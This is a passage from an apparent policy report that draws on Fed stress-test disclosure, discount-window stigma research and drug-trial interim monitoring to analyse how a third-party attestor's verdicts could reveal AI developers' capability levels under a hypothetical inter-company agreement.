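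For years the Federal Reserve published its stress test results but withheld much of the method. In December 2024, industry associations sued to make it consult the public on its models and scenarios (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025). The Fed's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) proposed holding such consultations every year. A Fed memo from October 2025 says the published documents would generally include each model's equations, variables and coefficients. In February 2026 the Fed issued the final scenarios for that year's test, with the supporting models and data. It also voted to leave existing capital buffers unchanged until 2027 while it overhauls the tests, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026).

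A bank that knows the scenario in advance could rearrange its holdings to do well in it. One proposed change would make this harder. According to Mondaq's *US Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency*, the Fed would publish proposed scenarios by 15 October and test banks' positions as of 30 September instead of 31 December. If the scenarios come out in October, banks would see them too late to change the positions being tested.

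An attestor that wanted to publish its capability test could copy this sequence. Alder would first submit a cryptographic fingerprint of its model, and the attestor would then release the questions. Outsiders could check that the test was fair, and Alder couldn't train that model on the questions. But Birch could run the published test on Alder's released products, which would help it guess how the unreleased model had scored. The attestor would also need new questions each year.

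### Finding borrowers in the weekly totals

The Fed's discount window makes short-term loans to banks, usually overnight. Bankers fear that borrowing there will look like a sign of trouble, a problem known as stigma. *Central Bank Lending Lessons from the 2023 Bank Crisis* (Sablik, 2024) quotes William Demchak, the chief executive of PNC, as saying that if you use the window for anything but a test, you "effectively have told the world you failed".

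Since 2010 the law has required the Fed to name borrowers after about two years. But it also publishes a weekly balance sheet with figures for each of its 12 regional districts. If lending jumps in a district with only one or two large banks, outsiders can guess who borrowed.

In March 2020 the Fed began combining each district's loans with its much larger securities holdings in its weekly figures. According to Truth in Accounting, the Fed said this supported its goal of encouraging banks to use the discount window. Steven Kelly, a researcher at Yale, shows that the weekly figures can still reveal a large bank's borrowing. Suppose the Fed holds $4 trillion of securities, a district's usual share is 5%, and the district's combined figure is $210 billion. Its securities should be about $200 billion, so its loans are about $10 billion. The calculation is easiest when the Fed isn't buying bonds,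 because a jump in a district's total is then probably lending. In the Mercatus Center's *Steven Kelly on the Financial Stability Implications of the Discount Window*, Kelly recalls that the *Wall Street Journal* published a chart of borrowing by district in the week Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023.

Even a national total can reveal one bank's borrowing. After First Republic failed on 1 May 2023, discount window loans fell within a week from $73.9 billion to $5.3 billion, according to Kitco's *Fed data shows failed bank First Republic was key central bank borrower* (2023). If no other bank's borrowing had changed, First Republic would have accounted for 93% of the earlier total. The total hid the bank's share only while the bank was included in it. Cartels' pooled sales figures had the same weakness, and so does a joint report on six AI developers if one of them leaves the agreement between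 reports.

Beyhaghi and Gerlach (2023) provide the best test of whether investors use such clues, in *Adverse Selection in Central Bank Lending*. They had confidential records of 42,726 loans to 2,958 institutions between 2003 and 2019, all from before the Fed merged the figures. They found no significant fall in share prices after banks borrowed. During the financial crisis, borrowers' shares even rose by about 1% over three days, perhaps because investors could see that those banks were meeting their obligations.

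They also looked at weeks when a district's lending was more than three standard deviations above its average for the past year. Neither the average bank in the district nor its two largest banks had unusual returns when the figures came out. Nor did banks in small districts that were at least three times as large as the next largest bank there, which should be the easiest to identify.

This is good evidence that the totals seldom moved prices, but it doesn't rule out that outsiders sometimes identified a borrower. The median loan was only $3.13 million, too small to show up in a district's total, and very few cases involved a dominant bank during the crisis. Investors also had a reason to try to identify borrowers, since Beyhaghi and Gerlach found that, after allowing for public information, borrowers were about three times as likely to fail as other banks.

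A study of March 2023 points the other way. Fischl-Lanzoni, Hiti and Sarkar (2026), in *Does the Stock Market Stigmatize Banks that Borrow from the Fed?*, measured how closely banks' share prices followed four financial weaknesses before and after each bank's first loan. According to EconoTimes' *New York Fed study finds bank borrowing stigma differs by facility* (2026), 33 banks borrowed from the Fed's discount window, 34 borrowed from a new emergency programme, and 207 borrowed from neither. Ten of the borrowers used both. Among banks that used only the window, investors became more sensitive to uninsured deposits and weak capital four to seven trading days after the loan. There was no detectable change for banks that used only the emergency programme.

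Investors may have inferred which banks were using the discount window, or they may have noticed the same problems that led those banks to use it. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues say they can't fully separate these explanations. The difference between the two facilities wasn't statistically decisive, and only 23 banks used the discount window alone.

### Whether a two-year delay reduced the fear

Banks have paid higher interest to avoid borrowing from the Fed's discount window. During the financial crisis, the Fed also auctioned loans to the same banks against the same collateral. On 22 September 2008, a week after Lehman Brothers collapsed, 32 institutions borrowed at 3.75% in the auction, although the window would have lent them the same amount for the same period at 2.25%. Beyhaghi and Gerlach count 71 domestic banks that overpaid in this way at least once, 13 of which never used the window.

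That was before the law on delayed disclosure. In *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis*, Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar (2024) cover the ten years from 2014 and find that the fear persisted. They looked for banks that borrowed overnight from other institutions at a higher rate than the window charged. These banks would have saved 10.1% in interest by using the window, compared with 7.5% during the financial crisis. Such borrowing became more common eight months before the 2023 bank runs and had not faded much a year after them, despite the two-year delay and the merged district figures.

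In *Stigma and the Discount Window* (August 2026), Scott objected that the loan terms could explain some of this reluctance. The window requires collateral, while loans between banks in this market don't, so a bank might reasonably pay a little more to keep its assets free. Armantier and colleagues had already considered this explanation. They point out that two-thirds of the collateral at the window in 2023 was assets that private lenders typically won't accept, and calculate that in March 2023 the average bank overpaying on a given day could have obtained three-quarters of the money at the window with collateral it had already placed there. Loan terms therefore seem unlikely to explain most of the overpayment.

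Sablik reports that all 22 banks that suffered runs that month borrowed from the Federal Home Loan Banks, but only some borrowed from the Fed, which discloses much more about its lending. This is weaker evidence of fear, because banks routinely borrow from the Home Loan Banks.

This doesn't prove that delay is useless. Before 2010 the Fed didn't name individual borrowers, so the two-year rule made lending more open. Testing whether delay calms banks would require comparing it with prompt disclosure. The nearest example is from the Great Depression, when the Clerk of the House of Representatives published partial lists of banks that had borrowed from a government lender. Beyhaghi and Gerlach cite research showing that depositors withdrew more from the named banks than from unnamed borrowers, and that banks then became reluctant to borrow. A two-year delay probably prevents most of this harm,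 since the emergency is over by the time the names appear. The records for early 2023 came out in 2025, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025), long after the three large banks at the centre of the crisis had failed.

Secrecy may also add to the fear. Beyhaghi and Gerlach suggest that banks avoid borrowing partly because they can't see that earlier borrowers came to no harm. Fed supervisors, who have the best access to lending records, were no more likely than state supervisors to downgrade a bank that had borrowed, but bankers had no way to check this.

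The closest AI parallel is a developer that wants the attestor to investigate a worrying test result outside the normal schedule. If Alder thinks that Birch will hear of the request, it may not make it, even with a promise that the date won't be published for two years. One proposal for the discount window is to make every bank borrow substantial amounts regularly and at random times, so that a loan is no longer a signal. An attestor could carry out random extra checks on every developer, so that a requested one wouldn't stand out.

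Occasional gestures are unlikely to end the stigma of borrowing from the discount window. The eight largest US banks tried to break it in March 2020 by announcing together that they had borrowed from the window. In June 2026 the chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, Travis Hill, still called the problem unsolved, according to *FDIC floats counting discount window borrowing toward liquidity* (Ni, 2026).

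The link between borrowing and a bank's health can also change. In the data from 2014 to 2024, banks that used the window were less likely to fail than a typical bank, while those that paid extra to avoid it were more than three times as likely to fail. An investor who still assumed, based on the earlier period, that borrowers were the weak banks would have been wrong. Birch could make a similar mistake by assuming that requests for extra checks always come from the most advanced developers.

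### What "continue" reveals about a drug trial

In a blinded drug trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is receiving the drug. The company running the trial, called the sponsor, usually doesn't know either, because knowing might tempt it to change how it recruits patients or measures results. A data monitoring board of independent experts sees the unblinded figures at planned points and tells the sponsor only whether to continue, change or stop the trial.

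Suppose a trial plans to enrol 400 patients, half on the drug and half on a placebo, and scores their health on a scale where individual results have a standard deviation of 10 points. The board looks at the data when 200 patients have finished. Under the published rules, it recommends stopping for success if the drug group is ahead by at least 4 points, and for futility if it isn't ahead. A recommendation to continue therefore means the drug group is ahead by more than 0 but less than 4 points.

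The table shows what an investor would conclude after initially thinking the drug equally likely to be useless or to add 3 points.

| Recommendation | Drug group's lead | Chance beforehand | Information (bits) | Investor's new estimate that the drug works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Between 0 and 4 points | 62% | 0.7 | 60% |
| Stop for futility | 0 or less | 26% | 2.0 | 3% |
| Stop for success | 4 points or more | 12% | 3.0 | 99% |

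"Continue" is like a pass on a capability limit. It rules out the extremes, but most people expected it, so it changes the investor's estimate only slightly. The investor learns almost everything they want to know from either kind of stop.

Stopping a trial early can also mislead investors. In March 2019 Biogen ended two trials of its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after an interim analysis predicted failure, and its shares fell by about 29% in a day. In October it announced that a larger dataset showed success in one of the two trials, and the shares rose by about 26%. Investors clearly treated a prediction from incomplete data as close to final, though one case doesn't show how much share prices usually move. Rivals might treat a false alarm from an attestor the same way.

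### Calculating the effect from a new sample size

Some trials have an adaptive design, in which the sponsor specifies in advance how the trial can change based on interim data. One common change is to enrol more patients when the drug seems to work less well than hoped. The size of the increase can reveal the interim result.

Suppose the same trial's protocol requires the board, if the trial continues, to choose a new size that gives an 85% chance of detecting an effect as large as the interim lead, d. At the usual 5% significance level, this takes about 1,800/d² patients in each group. The original plan of 200 per group matches a lead of 3 points. If the sponsor announces that the trial will grow to 900 patients, or 450 per group, anyone who knows the formula can solve 1,800/d² = 450 and find that the drug is ahead by 2 points. The investor would then put the probability that the drug works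 at 68%. If the trial had grown to 3,600 patients, the lead would have been 1 point and the probability 32%.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises sponsors to limit what observers can infer. As *FDA´s Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials* summarises the guidance, a sponsor that enlarges a trial could tell the hospitals only that it hasn't yet reached its enrolment target, without saying what the new target is. Investors may still find the new target if the sponsor updates the trial's entry in a public registry.

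The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators agree on common standards, released a draft guideline on adaptive trials for consultation in June 2025, according to *ICH E20 Draft Guideline on Adaptive Design for Clinical Trials*. RAPS's *ICH releases E20 guideline to assist sponsors* reports that the draft requires stricter safeguards when a trial's new size depends on unblinded data. A sponsor can avoid most of the problem by using blinded data, for example to check whether patients' scores vary more than expected. The new size then reveals how variable the data are but almost nothing about whether the drug works.

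If the change has to depend on the drug's effect, the sponsor can keep the formula out of the published protocol or limit the board to a few fixed sizes. For example, if the board can enlarge the trial only to 600 patients, and does so for any lead between 1.5 and 2.5 points, outsiders who see the increase would learn that the lead is in that range but not the exact figure. With fixed sizes, the trial will sometimes be larger or smaller than it needs to be.

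Drug companies compete, but a sponsor doesn't hold back its own drug in return for a rival doing the same. The board's verdict only has to protect patients and keep the trial sound, so competitors don't need to learn anything from it. In an AI agreement, part of the purpose is for Birch to have confidence in the verdict. A sponsor can also run a trial without knowing the interim results, while a developer normally knows how capable its models are and can choose when to break its promise. And interim results need to stay secret only until the trial ends, when the sponsor usually wants to publish the outcome, but Alder's capability level may stay sensitive for as long as the race lasts.

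The arithmetic of the sample size does carry over, because any penalty or remedy scaled to the size of a breach can reveal that size. Suppose the signatories agreed to suspend a developer's training for two weeks for each level above the limit of 8. If the attestor announced a six-week suspension, Birch would know that Alder was at level 11. A fixed-length suspension, such as the two-month one that deterred cheating in the repeated game, would reveal only that Alder had failed.
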